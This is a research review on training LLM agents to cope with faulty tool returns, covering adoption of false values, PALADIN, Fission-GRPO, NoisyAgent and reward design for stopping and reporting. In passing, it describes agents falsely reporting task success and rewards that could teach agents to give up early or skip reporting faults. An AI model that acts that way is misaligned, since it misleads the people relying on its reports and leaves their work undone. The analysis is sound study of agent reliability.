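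It is also unclear whether the probe detects a mismatch between the number and the calculation, which would be close to noticing the fault, or only the look of the number. The sum of two numbers with three decimal places needs at most three, while the same sum multiplied by an arbitrary factor usually has more. Using different problems for training and testing does not remove this cue. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) describes control tasks that a probe can solve only by memorising, which help to show how much the probe itself contributes. A more direct control would show the model the same altered-looking number after two calculations, one for which it is right and one for which it is wrong.

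A high AUROC is encouraging for a training study because it suggests that there may be a signal that training could connect to behaviour. It can't replace a behavioural measure, since the agent adopted every false return in this test.

### Counting only the faults that arrived

An agent can't adopt a value it never received. If it skips the search, or words its query so that the false answer doesn't come up, the episode says nothing about how it handles false returns. Over all episodes,

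share ending in the false value = exposure rate × adoption rate

where the exposure rate is the share of episodes in which the false value reached the agent. Training can lower the left-hand side by lowering either factor, and only the adoption rate concerns trust in what a tool returns.

Yang and colleagues trained Gemma-4-12B to imitate a teacher model's token probabilities on search results, 80% of them corrupted. Before training, the false value reached the model on 359 of 418 test questions, and the model adopted it in 79.1% of those cases. After training, the false value reached the model on only 91 questions, and the model adopted it in 81.3% of those cases. The model was no more resistant to false values, and its clean accuracy had fallen from 93.1% to 58.6%. Dividing by all 418 questions would have made it look much more resistant, because the share of false answers fell from about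 68% to 18%.

For other faults too, a run can show whether the agent detected the fault only if the fault fired. Kraishan's missing-tool fault fired in only 71% of its trials, because some agents never called the tool. The analysis leaves out every trial in which no fault fired. Yang and colleagues apply this condition to search, but they calculate their main code-executor rates over all scheduled runs, so a model lowered its rate when it did the sum without the executor.

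Counting only exposed episodes can distort a comparison, because the model may receive the false value on different questions in each condition. When Yang and colleagues told GPT-5.4-mini to compare search results with what it knew, the measured adoption rate fell from 72.0% to 56.1%. On the 316 questions where the model received the false value both with and without the instruction, the rate fell only from 70.2% to 67.1%. Most of the apparent gain came from 85 questions where the model received the false value only with the instruction, and it adopted the value on just 13 of them. A before-and-after comparison should use only the questions where the model received the false value both times, or start every run from a saved trajectory that already contains it.

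### The least a training study should report

Four measurements, each taken before and after training, would rule out the most obvious misreadings:

| Measurement | Episodes to count | What could mislead without it |
|---|---|---|
| Adoption rate | Those in which the false value arrived | A higher pass rate that comes from lucky retries |
| Clean accuracy | All those with only correct returns | An agent that looks robust because it ignores its tools |
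| False distrust rate | Every correct return | An agent that looks alert because it doubts everything |
| Disclosure | Those in which the false value arrived, split by whether the agent adopted it | An agent that refunds $89 but leaves the shop with a wrong record |

The false distrust rate can reveal problems that clean accuracy misses. An agent may question a correct price, look up the invoice, confirm the price and refund the right amount. Its accuracy doesn't drop, but it has taken extra steps and perhaps worried the customer.

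The runs before and after training should also share the same settings. Yang and colleagues treat one of their own comparisons, of Qwen3-30B before and after GRPO, as merely descriptive because the two sets of runs handled context differently. Sample size matters as well. With 400 exposed episodes on each side and adoption near 80%, the 95% margin on the difference is

1.96 × √(2 × 0.8 × 0.2 / 400) ≈ 0.055

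or about 5.5 points, if the episodes are independent. Using the same questions both times usually narrows the margin, but a change of two or three points in a test of this size is weak evidence that training did anything.

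## Can agents learn to recover from announced errors by studying repaired trajectories?

When an error is announced, as with a timeout, the agent can see that a call has failed, so it mostly has to learn what to do next. One way to teach this is to fine-tune the model on trajectories in which a call fails and the agent then recovers. In *PALADIN*, Vuddanti, Shah and colleagues (2026) made more than 50,000 such examples, using a stronger model as the teacher.

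### How PALADIN writes its repairs

PALADIN takes its tasks and tool descriptions from ToolBench, a large collection for training and testing agents. It turns them into training data in four steps:

1. A simulator runs a task and injects a failure at a chosen turn.
2. A parser finds the first failed call and cuts the trajectory off there.
3. GPT-5, the teacher, reads the task, the tools, the history and the error, and writes the rest of the trajectory. It works from a dictionary of more than 55 failures with recommended responses, and it labels the corrective steps "Recovery".
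4. The repaired trajectories become SFT data, mixed with fault-free ones in a ratio of four to one.

The failures follow ToolScan, a taxonomy with seven classes: calls to tools that don't exist, invented arguments, invalid calls, partly completed calls, invalid outputs, faulty intermediate reasoning, and failures while handling an earlier failure. Several of these are the agent's mistakes, not tool faults. The dictionary is organised around the messages an agent would see. It recommends retrying after a server error (HTTP 500) with increasingly long pauses and giving up after three or four attempts, but stopping at once and reporting the problem if permission is denied (HTTP 403).

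PALADIN adds a second term to the SFT loss:

L = L_SFT + λ·L_rec

L_SFT is the usual loss over successful trajectories. L_rec is the same loss computed only on the text that follows a "Recovery" label, so λ sets how much extra weight the corrective steps get.

PALADIN also uses the dictionary at run time. When a call fails, it looks up the stored failure most similar to the observed one,

f* = arg min over i of d(f_obs, f_i)

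and the agent carries out the response stored with f*. Here f_obs is the observed error, f_i is a dictionary entry, and d measures the distance between two error signatures.

A weakness of this pipeline is that a language model supplies both the repair and the evidence that it worked. In the dictionary's entry for authentication errors, the assistant proposes refreshing its access tokens and synchronising the system clock, and a tool return then confirms both. Few real tools would let an agent do either. Chen and colleagues raise the related objection in Bench2Robust that PALADIN doesn't control whether a task is still solvable after the failure. An example may therefore teach the agent to give up when another tool would have worked, or to keep trying when the task can't be solved.

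### What fine-tuning adds and what retrieval adds

Vuddanti and colleagues trained four models and tested them on PaladinEval, a set of ToolBench tasks with injected failures. The recovery rate is the share of failures from which the agent recovers. One comparison model learned from successful ToolBench trajectories only. Another, called CRITIC, checks each call for errors and picks a response from a ready-made list, which it can consult 70% of the time. The recovery rates, in percent, were:

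| Model | Untrained | Trained on successes | CRITIC | PALADIN without retrieval | PALADIN | PALADIN, unseen errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B | 23.8 | 32.8 | 76.3 | 61.4 | 89.7 | 87.4 |
| Qwen-2.5-14B | 37.7 | 33.5 | 81.7 | 73.3 | 94.7 | 91.4 |
| AM-Thinking-V1 | 49.9 | 51.4 | 89.9 | 81.2 | 96.1 | 93.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 21.8 | 49.2 | 63.4 | 48.6 | 79.8 | 71.6 |

The paper's main result is Gemma's rise from 23.75% to 89.86%. The results table lists 89.68%, so 89.86% probably has two digits swapped.

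Fine-tuning without retrieval raised recovery by 27 to 38 points over the untrained models, and retrieval added another 15 to 31. Without retrieval, PALADIN scored below CRITIC on all four models. Three models did much better after training on recoveries than after training on successes alone, but Llama did not (48.6% versus 49.2%). The experiment did not test an untrained model that could consult the dictionary after every error. CRITIC is the closest comparison, and its results suggest that much of the benefit comes from having the right advice when a call fails.

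Vuddanti and colleagues also trained agents on injected failures without the teacher's recoveries. They report, without giving figures, that these agents learned to retry once and rarely changed their plan or switched tools.

An agent can recover from an error without completing the task, since the recommended response to some errors is to stop. Gemma's task success rose from 23.6% to 78.4% in the results table, although the text and a chart give the second figure as 87.4%. Agents also falsely reported success after a smaller share of failures. PALADIN's "catastrophic success rate" is one minus this share, so higher is better, and it rose from 29.0% to 82.6%. However, the average task took more steps, up from 2.1 to 3.2.

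For the last column of the table, the researchers injected errors that were not in the dictionary. The four models kept 90% to 97% of their recovery rates, with a mean of 95.2%. In the abstract, the same figure is given for unseen tools instead. Removing retrieval lowered recovery rates far more than changing the errors did, so many of the new errors were probably similar enough to old ones for the old advice to work.

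All of these rates depend heavily on GPT-5. It wrote the recoveries in the training data, simulated the tools during the test, and graded the agents against guidelines that list the valid responses. An agent trained to imitate GPT-5's recoveries has an advantage under that grader, which could inflate the gap between PALADIN and the untrained models. The ranking of PALADIN with and without retrieval is less vulnerable to this problem because both versions were trained on GPT-5's recoveries.

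### Why fixed corrections go out of date

A second problem affects any set of corrections written before training begins. As the model learns, it stops making some errors and starts making others, but the training set still contains the old ones. *SENTINEL* (2026) describes SFT as off-policy for this reason, meaning that the model learns from situations that another policy's actions produced. (A policy is a model's current way of choosing actions.)

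The model's overall recovery rate is

R = Σ_e P(e)·R(e)

where P(e) is the share of its errors that are of type e, and R(e) is how often it recovers from that type. Suppose, with invented figures, that 80% of a model's errors are badly formatted calls and 20% are wrong values. After training, it recovers from 90% of the first type and 30% of the second. On the errors in the training set, R is 78%. But if training has also taught the model to format its calls, and only 20% of its remaining errors are of that type, then R on its current errors is 42%.

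Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues (2024), in *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning*, observed this mismatch on competition mathematics. They fine-tuned Gemini 1.5 Flash on pairs of wrong and right answers, then had it attempt each problem twice. During training, it became better at correcting first answers from the original model but worse at correcting its own. By the end, its second attempts were only 1.8 percentage points more accurate than its first.

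The mismatch matters less for faults that come from the service, such as timeouts, than for faults that come from the agent, such as badly chosen arguments. A timeout message looks the same however the agent has changed, so a stored example of one should stay useful for longer. PALADIN's taxonomy contains both kinds of fault, so some of its 50,000 repairs may become outdated sooner than others.

### Fission-GRPO: practising on fresh failures

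In *Robust Tool Use via Fission-GRPO*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), a different team from RITE's, generate the corrections during training. Each round starts with ordinary GRPO, in which the model makes eight attempts at a query. The training program then collects the attempts whose tool calls were badly formatted or didn't fully match the correct call, and adds an error message to each. A badly formatted call gets a standard parser message. For a wrong tool or argument, a second model, the error simulator, writes the message. The simulator is a Qwen3-32B model fine-tuned on about 2,000 examples with messages written by Claude Sonnet 4.

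The failed attempt then becomes a new training prompt:

x_corr = [x; τ_err; f]

Here x is the original conversation, τ_err the failed attempt and f the error message. The current model makes several new attempts from this point, and GRPO compares them with one another. The program works through the newest failures first, so the model mostly practises on its recent errors.

The message also helps with groups in which every attempt fails, from which GRPO learns nothing. Suppose a model has a 2% chance of making the right call unaided and a 30% chance after reading the message. With eight attempts and a reward of 1 or 0, the share of groups containing both successes and failures is

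1 − 0.98^8 ≈ 0.15 without the message

1 − 0.7^8 − 0.3^8 ≈ 0.94 with it

The real reward is less stark, since it gives partial credit for the format, the choice of tool and the arguments.

On the multi-turn part of BFCL v4, a test of tool calling that allows retries, Zhang and colleagues report these accuracies for three sizes of Qwen3. The column for the fixed message shows a version that always used the same generic error text:

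| Model | Untrained | GRPO | Fission-GRPO, fixed message | Fission-GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7B | 7.8% | 17.1% | 17.8% | 20.4% |
| 4B | 19.4% | 36.4% | 37.3% | 40.9% |
| 8B | 28.8% | 42.8% | 44.0% | 46.8% |

Fission-GRPO raised the 8B model's rate of success after at least one error by an average of 5.7 points over GRPO, and its rate of success without any error by 1.75 points. Most of the gain therefore came from recovery. Extra computation doesn't explain the gain, because GRPO scored 41.8% with as many updates as Fission-GRPO. On the retail tasks of TAU-Bench, which simulates customer service, the 8B model scored 51.3% after Fission-GRPO and 39.1% after GRPO.

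These gains are modest compared with PALADIN's. The BFCL category scores are all multiples of half a point, which suggests that each of the four categories has 200 tasks. With 800 tasks in total, the 95% margin of error on the 8B model's four-point gain would be about 4.9 points if the two sets of results were independent. The result is more convincing than this margin alone suggests, because the same ordering appears at all three model sizes.

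The fixed message accounts for less than a third of the gain at every size, so the content of the feedback matters more than the chance to try again. However, the simulator has the correct call when it writes that feedback. Human annotators judged that 96 of 100 messages did not reveal the answer, but the paper's example of an acceptable message states that a parameter "expects value OPEN", which nearly supplies the answer.

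In one test case, the agent has moved a log file into another folder, and a later search for the file in its old location fails with an error. The GRPO model guesses a path and then invents an argument that the listing command doesn't accept. The Fission-GRPO model runs a command to find the file, changes to the right folder and repeats the search.

In *ReTerm*, Xie, Feng and colleagues (2026) found a similar benefit for agents that work in a computer terminal. They save the whole state of the machine after a failed attempt and let the model continue from there in 16 parallel attempts. Their 9-billion-parameter model solved 20.2% of the tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0 before training, 25.8% after SFT on a teacher's repairs, 28.0% with standard GRPO and 34.8% with practice on its own recent failures. The benchmark has 89 tasks, so the difference between 28.0% and 34.8% is about six tasks.

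Training on failures can also lower accuracy. In *Correcting or Continuing?*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a student model using a teacher's scores on the student's own attempts. When they used only problems that the student was failing, accuracy fell in all eight configurations. The same procedure raised accuracy by 4.6 points when failures didn't dominate the training. Fission-GRPO and ReTerm both also train on ordinary tasks, which may be one reason they avoid this problem.

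### How far this helps with silent faults

Agents already notice most announced errors, so training on them mainly improves what happens afterwards. The effect of that improvement depends on how often the agent notices a fault in the first place. At the noticing rates in Kraishan's experiment (88% for announced errors and 44% for silent faults), training that raised the pass rate after noticing by 20 points and changed nothing else would bring an overall gain of

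0.88 × 20 = 17.6 points for announced errors

0.44 × 20 = 8.8 points for silent faults

Even the second figure is generous, because retrying may clear a timeout but is unlikely to correct a wrong price in a database.

PALADIN's retrieval can't help in that case, since a normal order record has no error signature to look up. Fission-GRPO has a subtler limitation. If the agent called the refund tool for $189 during training, the simulator would compare this with the correct call for $89 and return an error, whereas a real refund tool would accept the call and pay. The model therefore practises correcting the mistake with a warning that it won't get in real use.

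This kind of training could even make silent faults harder for the model to notice. If nearly every fault in the training data comes with an error message, the model can learn that a return without one is safe. PALADIN mentions silent failures among the faults its simulator can inject, but doesn't report results for them separately. Neither PALADIN nor Fission-GRPO includes the adoption rate in its metrics.

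Collecting real failures doesn't remove this bias. In *Agent-Reflex*, Dong, Yang and colleagues (2026) logged 177,700 tool returns from nine public benchmarks and built their injected faults from the 24,510 that were errors. A wrong price in an otherwise normal record would have counted among the other 153,190 returns. *Failure Makes the Agent Stronger* (2025), which trains agents to repair failed calls, lists noisy tool outputs among the problems that its tests may not cover.

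Better evidence that repaired trajectories can teach agents to notice errors comes from mistakes that agents make themselves. In *CUA-Recovery*, Hu, Li and colleagues (2026) studied agents that operate desktop applications and make errors such as choosing records from the wrong year. No message follows these errors, which become evident after a median of 17 steps. To make training examples, the researchers stopped a failed run after the mistake and had a model continue it with a hint about which step was wrong. They kept only the continuations that completed the task and deleted the hint, so the trained model had to find the mistake unaided.

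After SFT on 8,577 of these examples, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B recognised a problem in 35.2% of its own failed histories, up from 19.9%. The same amount of training on successful trajectories raised the rate only to 23.6%. Every history in this test contains a mistake, so the rise could partly reflect a tendency to report problems whether or not they exist. But the model also completed more tasks from a fresh start (24.5%, up from 9.2%), so that tendency is unlikely to explain the whole rise.

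Repair improved much less. When the model took over immediately after the mistake, it completed 4.7% of tasks in at least one of three tries, up from 1.2% before training. When it started 20 or more steps after the mistake, it completed none, either before or after training. Hu and colleagues also tested six agents without this training, which succeeded in 15.6% of the runs where they recognised the mistake and 12.2% of the others. Agents often identified the problem but left the damaged files or records unchanged.

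The same method could produce examples for false tool returns. A teacher told that the $189 price is false could continue the trajectory by checking the invoice. The researchers could then delete the hint, as long as the agent still has some evidence against the price.

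## How is reinforcement learning kept stable when some tool returns are false?

GRPO doesn't need a teacher, but it scores each rollout against others from the same prompt, which is unfair when a fault injector corrupts only some of them. Suppose the order lookup returns the correct $89 in one rollout and $189 in another, and the agent refunds whatever amount it sees. Only the first rollout earns the reward, although the agent behaved the same way in both.

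*Learning to Act under Noise*, by Chen and colleagues (not the Bench2Robust team), proposes a method called NoisyAgent for keeping training stable. For each task, some rollouts run with working tools and a customer who makes clear requests, and others run with injected noise. Training compares each rollout only with others in the same condition, and a schedule adds more noise as the agent learns to cope with it. The method builds on GSPO, a variant of GRPO that limits how far an update can change the probability of a whole response rather than of each token.

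### User noise and tool noise

A language model plays the customer in these tasks, and user noise changes that model's instructions before the conversation starts. The customer may be ambiguous (asking to return "the thing I ordered"), inconsistent (wanting an exchange and then a refund) or redundant (adding details that don't matter). An appendix lists a fourth kind of noise, requests outside the agent's scope. The task's goal stays the same, so the right outcome is still a refund of $89.

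Tool noise alters some returns in one of four ways, and not all of them are faults:

| Kind | What the order lookup might return | Announced or silent? |
|---|---|---|
| Failed | An error code and no record | Announced |
| Incomplete | A record that stops before the price | Silent if it looks complete, otherwise visible |
| Misleading | A price of $189 | Silent |
| Redundant | The correct price among needless details | Neither, since nothing is wrong or missing |

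### Comparing rollouts within each condition

NoisyAgent calculates the advantage separately for clean and noisy rollouts:

Â_clean = (r − μ_clean) / σ_clean

Â_noisy = (r − μ_noisy) / σ_noisy

Each μ and σ covers only the rewards in that condition. Suppose four clean rollouts earn 1, 1, 1 and 0, and four noisy rollouts of the same task earn 1, 0, 0 and 0. Pooling all eight gives a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.5. Separate groups have means of 0.75 and 0.25, with a standard deviation of about 0.43 in each. The advantages are then:

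| Rollout | Pooled | Separate |
|---|---|---|
| Clean success (three) | +1.00 | +0.58 |
| Clean failure (one) | −1.00 | −1.73 |
| Noisy success (one) | +1.00 | +1.73 |
| Noisy failure (three) | −1.00 | −0.58 |

Separate normalisation gives the successful noisy rollout three times the weight of a successful clean one. The extra weight makes sense if the agent succeeded by doing something unusual, such as checking the invoice, while it refunded the wrong amount in the other three noisy rollouts.

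Pooling also adds random variation to the updates. In the example, the pooled advantages average +0.5 over the clean rollouts and −0.5 over the noisy ones, so training makes whatever the agent did with working tools more likely and whatever it did with noisy tools less likely. The agent can't choose its condition, so these changes are unrelated to which actions were good. They would cancel out over very many rollouts, but not exactly in a small group. Normalising each condition separately removes them because the advantages in each condition then average zero.

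It can't remove the luck within a condition. One noisy rollout may receive a padded but correct record while another receives a false price. When rewards are 1 or 0 and a share p of the group succeeds, a success has an advantage of

√((1 − p) / p)

When only one of 32 noisy rollouts succeeds, its group-normalized advantage is 5.57. If it succeeded only because it received the mildest noise, training strongly reinforces actions that were no better than those in the other rollouts.

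Splitting the rollouts also leaves smaller groups, which more often contain no successes. If the agent succeeds in 5% of noisy rollouts, a group of 32 contains at least one success 81% of the time, but a group of four only 19% of the time. A noisy group with no successes provides no training signal, even if the clean rollouts of the same task do.

However the advantages are calculated, keeping some rollouts clean also penalises an agent that rejects every price.

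### When to add more noise

The schedule depends on the gap between the success rates in the two conditions:

Δ = P(success | clean) − P(success | noisy)

Training starts without noise. When Δ for a type of noise falls below 0.05, the schedule raises both the share of rollouts with that noise and its difficulty. Greater difficulty means altering returns more often for tool noise, and a more awkward customer for user noise. Noisy rollouts make up at most half of the total. In the example above, Δ is 0.75 − 0.25 = 0.5, so the noise would stay at its current level until the agent did much better in the noisy condition.

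A threshold of five points requires a precise estimate of the gap. The main text of the paper gives 32 tasks per batch with 64 rollouts each, while an appendix lists 16 tasks with 32 rollouts each. If half of the rollouts are noisy and about half of all rollouts succeed, the standard error of Δ over one batch would be

√(2 × 0.25 / 1024) ≈ 0.022 with the larger batch

√(2 × 0.25 / 256) ≈ 0.044 with the smaller one

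With the smaller batch, a true gap of nine points would be measured as below the threshold by chance in roughly one batch in five. The estimate of the gap is less reliable early in training, when few rollouts are noisy. Averaging over several batches would help, but the paper doesn't specify how many the schedule uses.

A small gap can also mean that the agent is bad at the task in both conditions. Before any training, Qwen3-8B completed 22.59% of the benchmark's telecom tasks without noise and 21.05% with it, a gap of only 1.5 points. A schedule based only on this gap would treat the model as ready for harder noise. Requiring a minimum success rate in the noisy condition would prevent this.

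### Results on noisy tasks

Chen and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B, then tested them on AgentNoiseBench, which adds user and tool noise to existing customer-service and shopping tasks. They also trained both models with GRPO, GSPO and DAPO (another variant of GRPO) in clean environments only. The GSPO models are the closest comparison, since NoisyAgent uses the same update rule. The table gives the average success rate over four attempts at each task, in percent:

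| Domain | 8B untrained | 8B GSPO | 8B NoisyAgent | 32B untrained | 32B GSPO | 32B NoisyAgent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retail | 24.12 | 31.80 | 36.40 | 31.14 | 37.72 | 43.20 |
| Airline | 23.00 | 32.50 | 38.00 | 31.50 | 39.00 | 46.00 |
| Telecom | 21.05 | 34.43 | 38.38 | 26.54 | 39.25 | 43.42 |
| Food delivery | 11.75 | 16.00 | 21.50 | 19.50 | 23.75 | 28.75 |
| In-store services | 8.50 | 15.00 | 16.25 | 14.75 | 17.50 | 22.00 |
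| Travel booking | 0.75 | 2.75 | 4.75 | 5.50 | 7.50 | 9.50 |

NoisyAgent scored higher than all three clean-trained versions in every domain at both sizes. Averaged over the six domains, it beat GSPO by 3.8 points for the 8B model and 4.7 points for the 32B model. Clean training had already raised the same averages by 7.2 and 6.0 points, which is more than half of the total improvement on noisy tasks.

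The gap between clean and noisy success tells a slightly different story. For the 8B model, the average gap was 4.5 points before training, 6.6 after GSPO and 4.1 after NoisyAgent. For the 32B model it was 7.2, 8.5 and 5.6. Clean training made both models better at noisy tasks, but it helped them even more when nothing went wrong. NoisyAgent brought the gap below its starting level, though only just for the smaller model. (It also scored slightly higher than GSPO on the tasks without noise.)

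On the delivery tasks, training with noise helped the 8B model only later in the run, and mostly on the noisy test. At first, the model learned at about the same pace with and without noise, and the first noisy rollouts may have set it back a little.

To find out which parts of the method mattered, Chen and colleagues removed them one at a time and retrained the 8B model. Their results on the noisy delivery tasks were:

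| Version | Average success |
|---|---|
| Full method | 21.50% |
| No schedule (constant difficulty) | 20.00% |
| No noise | 16.00% |
| Noise in every rollout | 13.25% |
| No training | 11.75% |

Training with noise in every rollout was worse than using none, and it left the model barely better than before training. The model also scored only 14.75% on the delivery tasks without noise, against 13.75% for the untrained model, so it had gained very little in either clean performance or robustness, rather than trading one for the other.

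The evidence for the schedule is much weaker. All the delivery scores are multiples of a quarter of a point, which fits 100 tasks with four attempts each. The full method's 1.5-point advantage over constant difficulty would then be a difference of six successes in 400 attempts. If the attempts were independent, the 95% margin of error on that difference would be about 5.6 points. The 5.5-point advantage over clean training is also close to the limit of what this test can detect, but the full method beat clean training in the other domains too. The four attempts don't capture variation between training runs. Measuring that would take a lot of compute, since each run took three to five days on 32 or 64 GPUs.

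No version kept the mixture of clean and noisy rollouts while pooling their advantages, so the experiment doesn't test separate normalisation. The closest version adds noise to every rollout, but this also removes the clean practice and at least doubles the largest share of noisy rollouts. It leaves no clean success rate for calculating Δ, so the schedule couldn't have worked as described. The result supports mixing in clean rollouts, but the case for normalising them separately still rests on the arithmetic.

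### How much noise is too much?

A simpler experiment varied only the error rate. In *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning for Long-Horizon Tool-Using Agents*, Wu, Sun and colleagues (2026) trained agents on TravelPlanner, a simulated travel agency with six search tools. A customer might ask for a three-day trip to Myrtle Beach for under $1,400. The agent's plan succeeds only if it meets every request and passes a set of common-sense checks, such as whether its hotels and restaurants exist in the database.

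Wu and colleagues first fine-tuned a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on successful trajectories, which brought its success rate to 12.2%. They then trained it with GRPO on 1,000 queries, with eight rollouts for each. During GRPO training, any tool call could fail at random with a message that the tool was unavailable. Each run used a fixed failure probability, from 0% to 10% per call. In the final test, every tool worked.

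With this reward and no injected errors, the model reached a success rate of 48.2%. The success rate changed only slightly when errors were injected during training at a rate of 5% or less. At 10%, the model learned more slowly and less steadily, and its success rate and other test scores clearly dropped.

Ten percent sounds mild, but the errors accumulate over a trajectory. The successful trajectories used for fine-tuning averaged 9.2 tool calls. If rollouts during reinforcement learning were about as long, the share with at least one error would be

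1 − 0.95^9.2 ≈ 0.38 at a 5% error rate

1 − 0.90^9.2 ≈ 0.62 at a 10% error rate

So training began to deteriorate when the share of rollouts with faults was somewhere between 40% and 60%. NoisyAgent's cap of 50% falls in that range, but this may be a coincidence, since the two experiments differ in model, tasks and kinds of fault, and a single error does less damage when the agent can call the tool again.

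Wu and colleagues attribute the drop to a lack of successful rollouts, which leaves GRPO with too little to reinforce. Their results on task difficulty fit this explanation. With a different reward and no injected errors, the same model reached 49.9% after training on a mixture of easy, medium and hard queries, but 25.9% after training on hard queries alone. Noise in every rollout may have similarly harmed the 8B model in the delivery test by leaving it too few tasks it could complete.

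The wording of the error message could also have contributed. It says the tool is not available, although each new call has at least a 90% chance of working. An agent that believes the message and plans a trip without looking up hotels will fail, when it would usually have succeeded by trying again. Wu and colleagues' system prompt for the task makes the agent more likely to believe the message, because it tells the agent to treat all tool outputs as authoritative and complete.

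Separate normalisation would be hard to apply to this design. Researchers could sort the rollouts afterwards by whether they hit an error, but an agent that makes more calls is more likely to hit one, so the two groups would differ in the agent's behaviour as well as the tools'. NoisyAgent avoids this problem by choosing each rollout's condition before the agent starts.

Wu and colleagues did not test the agents with failing tools, so the results show how much noisy training hurts performance when the tools work, but not whether the agents trained at 5% became better at recovering from errors. Every injected error was explicit, so the results also don't establish a safe rate for silent faults. A false hotel price can make the budget wrong without prompting a second call, so it might do more damage at the same rate.

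### Where NoisyAgent's gains may come from

NoisyAgent trained on silent faults, but its results don't show whether the agent learned to detect them, because the scores combine results for user noise and tool noise, and for announced errors and silent faults. In AgentNoiseBench, Wang and colleagues found that models from every family were more sensitive to tool noise than to user noise, so the two need separate scores. In Bench2Robust, Chen and colleagues separate episodes that call for a retry, a switch or a stop, so that each type can be analysed on its own.

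The 8B model's average gain of 3.8 points is pooled over all test attempts, so it could come entirely from those without misleading returns. For example, if 20% of the attempts contained a misleading return (an invented figure), a gain of 4.75 points on the other 80% would produce the whole average gain, even with no improvement on the 20%. The test noise also belongs to the same broad categories as the training noise, so the agent may simply have become familiar with it.

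The most detailed behavioural evidence suggests that much of the gain came from staying on task. In one retail example, a customer wants to return a keyboard and a mouse from two orders, and the tools occasionally produce errors and corrupted fields. The untrained 8B model finds both orders and gets the customer's confirmation, but then starts recommending desk lamps and never calls the return tool. The NoisyAgent model gets the same confirmation and returns both items.

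On 23 tasks in this domain, NoisyAgent succeeded under noise and the untrained model failed. In 78% of them, the untrained model had gathered all the information it needed but never took the final action. Better detection of false values is unlikely to explain those cases, since the untrained model already had the facts right. However, training without noise might have fixed some of the same failures, and a comparison with an untrained model can't rule that out.

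The number of tool calls also leaves it unclear whether the agent learned to check tool results. On noisy retail tasks, the 8B model made 13.9 calls per attempt before training, 13.7 after GSPO and 11.4 after NoisyAgent. Checking every price against an invoice would take more calls, so the drop is evidence against a general habit of checking. But the agent may still have learned to check selectively, if it dropped more pointless retries than it added checks.

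NoisyAgent also made the model write about twice as much to the customer on noisy retail tasks, from 2,014 tokens per attempt before training to 4,248 after. The trained model wrote almost as much without noise (3,923 tokens), so most of the increase wasn't a response to faults. Some of the text could have warned the customer that a tool return looked wrong, but Chen and colleagues do not report how often it did.

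## What should the reward pay for: finishing, stopping or reporting?

Suppose three refund agents receive the false price of $189. The first checks the invoice, refunds $89 and says nothing about the order record. The second does the same but also tells the shop that the record is wrong. The third can't open the invoice, so it hands the case to a person and explains why. A reward of 1 for the right refund and 0 for anything else gives the first two agents the same score. The third gets 0, the same as an agent that refunds $189. Training with that reward can teach an agent to get past a fault, but it gives the agent no reason to report one.

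### A reward for finishing

For Bench2Robust, Chen and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B, a small reasoning model, on simulated shop tasks with their fault injector switched on. Their reward is

R = E·P, if the agent completes the task

R = 0.3·(m/n)·P, if it doesn't

E = max(0.3, 1 − 0.02·max(0, T − 12))

T is the number of turns, and m is how many of the n required actions the agent carried out. P penalises repetition and is normally 1, but it falls to 0.5 if the agent makes the same call three times and to 0 for four or more. An agent that succeeds in 20 turns without repeating itself earns 1 − 0.02 × 8 = 0.84. One that fails after carrying out half the required actions earns 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15.

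The reward includes partial credit because a group of rollouts that all earn the same reward provides no training signal under DAPO, the training algorithm. Without partial credit, this happened on 38% of the training tasks.

Under this formula, reporting a silent fault adds nothing to the reward and can lower it, because each turn after the twelfth subtracts 0.02. Dividing by the group's standard deviation can magnify this small penalty. For example, if every rollout in a group refunds the right amount, but half of them spend two extra turns explaining that the order record is wrong, the rewards might be 0.84 and 0.80, with a mean of 0.82 and a standard deviation of 0.02. The rollouts that didn't report the fault then get an advantage of +1 and those that did get −1, which is as large as the difference between success and failure in a group split evenly between the two. An agent can avoid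 the penalty by fitting its report into a turn it needed anyway.

### Stopping earned no credit

When the injector blocks every route, the agent should hand the case to a person. The reward gives it at most partial credit for the required actions it completed, and that credit is the same whether it then hands the case over, invents a result or keeps trying. Chen and colleagues acknowledge this gap and don't claim that their agent learned when to stop.

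The formula in fact favours carrying on. A failed episode loses nothing for being long, so one more attempt can only help, as long as the agent doesn't repeat the same call. What pressure there was to stop came from the prompt, which told the agent to hand a case over only after considering the ways to recover, and from the curriculum:

| Phase | Retry works | Switch needed | No path remains | Condition for moving on |
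|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 0% | 0% | Average reward above 0.25 for three iterations |
| 2 | 80% | 20% | 0% | Switching and pass rates above 25% |
| 3 | 60% | 40% | 0% | Switching and pass rates above 25% |
| 4 | 40% | 50% | 10% | Hands over most impossible tasks in good time, with no decline on the others |
| 5 | 30% | 45% | 25% | None; training ends early if the agent keeps handing over too many cases |

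The condition on phase 4 checks whether the agent stops when it should and delays the next phase until it does, but it can't train the agent to stop at the right time.

The share of episodes in which the agent handed the case over rose from 23.7% in the early phases, which had no impossible tasks, to 33.3% in the later ones. The new mix of tasks could explain the whole rise. If the agent still handed over 23.7% of the solvable tasks and also handed over every impossible one, the overall share would be

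0.90 × 23.7 + 10 ≈ 31.3% in phase 4

0.75 × 23.7 + 25 ≈ 42.8% in phase 5

The observed figure is between these two. An agent with no working route left can do little except hand the case over, so an untrained model might also have handed over many of these cases.

Rewarding correct stops, an obvious remedy, could teach the agent to give up. Suppose a correct stop earned 1 and the agent couldn't yet tell which tasks were impossible. In phase 5, stopping immediately on every task would earn an average of 0.25. Attempting every task to the end would earn about 0.75 × 0.84 × q, where q is the pass rate on solvable tasks, assuming that each success takes 20 turns and failures earn nothing. Stopping immediately is then the better policy whenever q is below about 40%. The trained agent's pass rates on faulted test tasks were 26% and 39% without extra help at run time, so this is a realistic danger.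 One safeguard would be to reward a stop only if the agent has tried the available routes first.

Training also needed a restraint that had nothing to do with the task. Chen and colleagues added a KL penalty, a cost for moving away from the starting model:

cost = 0.02 × (average of log(new probability / starting probability))

Without the KL penalty, training collapsed within 25 to 30 iterations, as the agent's repetition rate passed 80%. Four identical calls reduce the reward to zero, but this probably stops discouraging repetition once every rollout in a group repeats itself, because they all earn zero and comparing them no longer gives a training signal. The KL penalty doesn't depend on the reward, so it still pulls the model back towards its earlier behaviour.

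### What the training achieved

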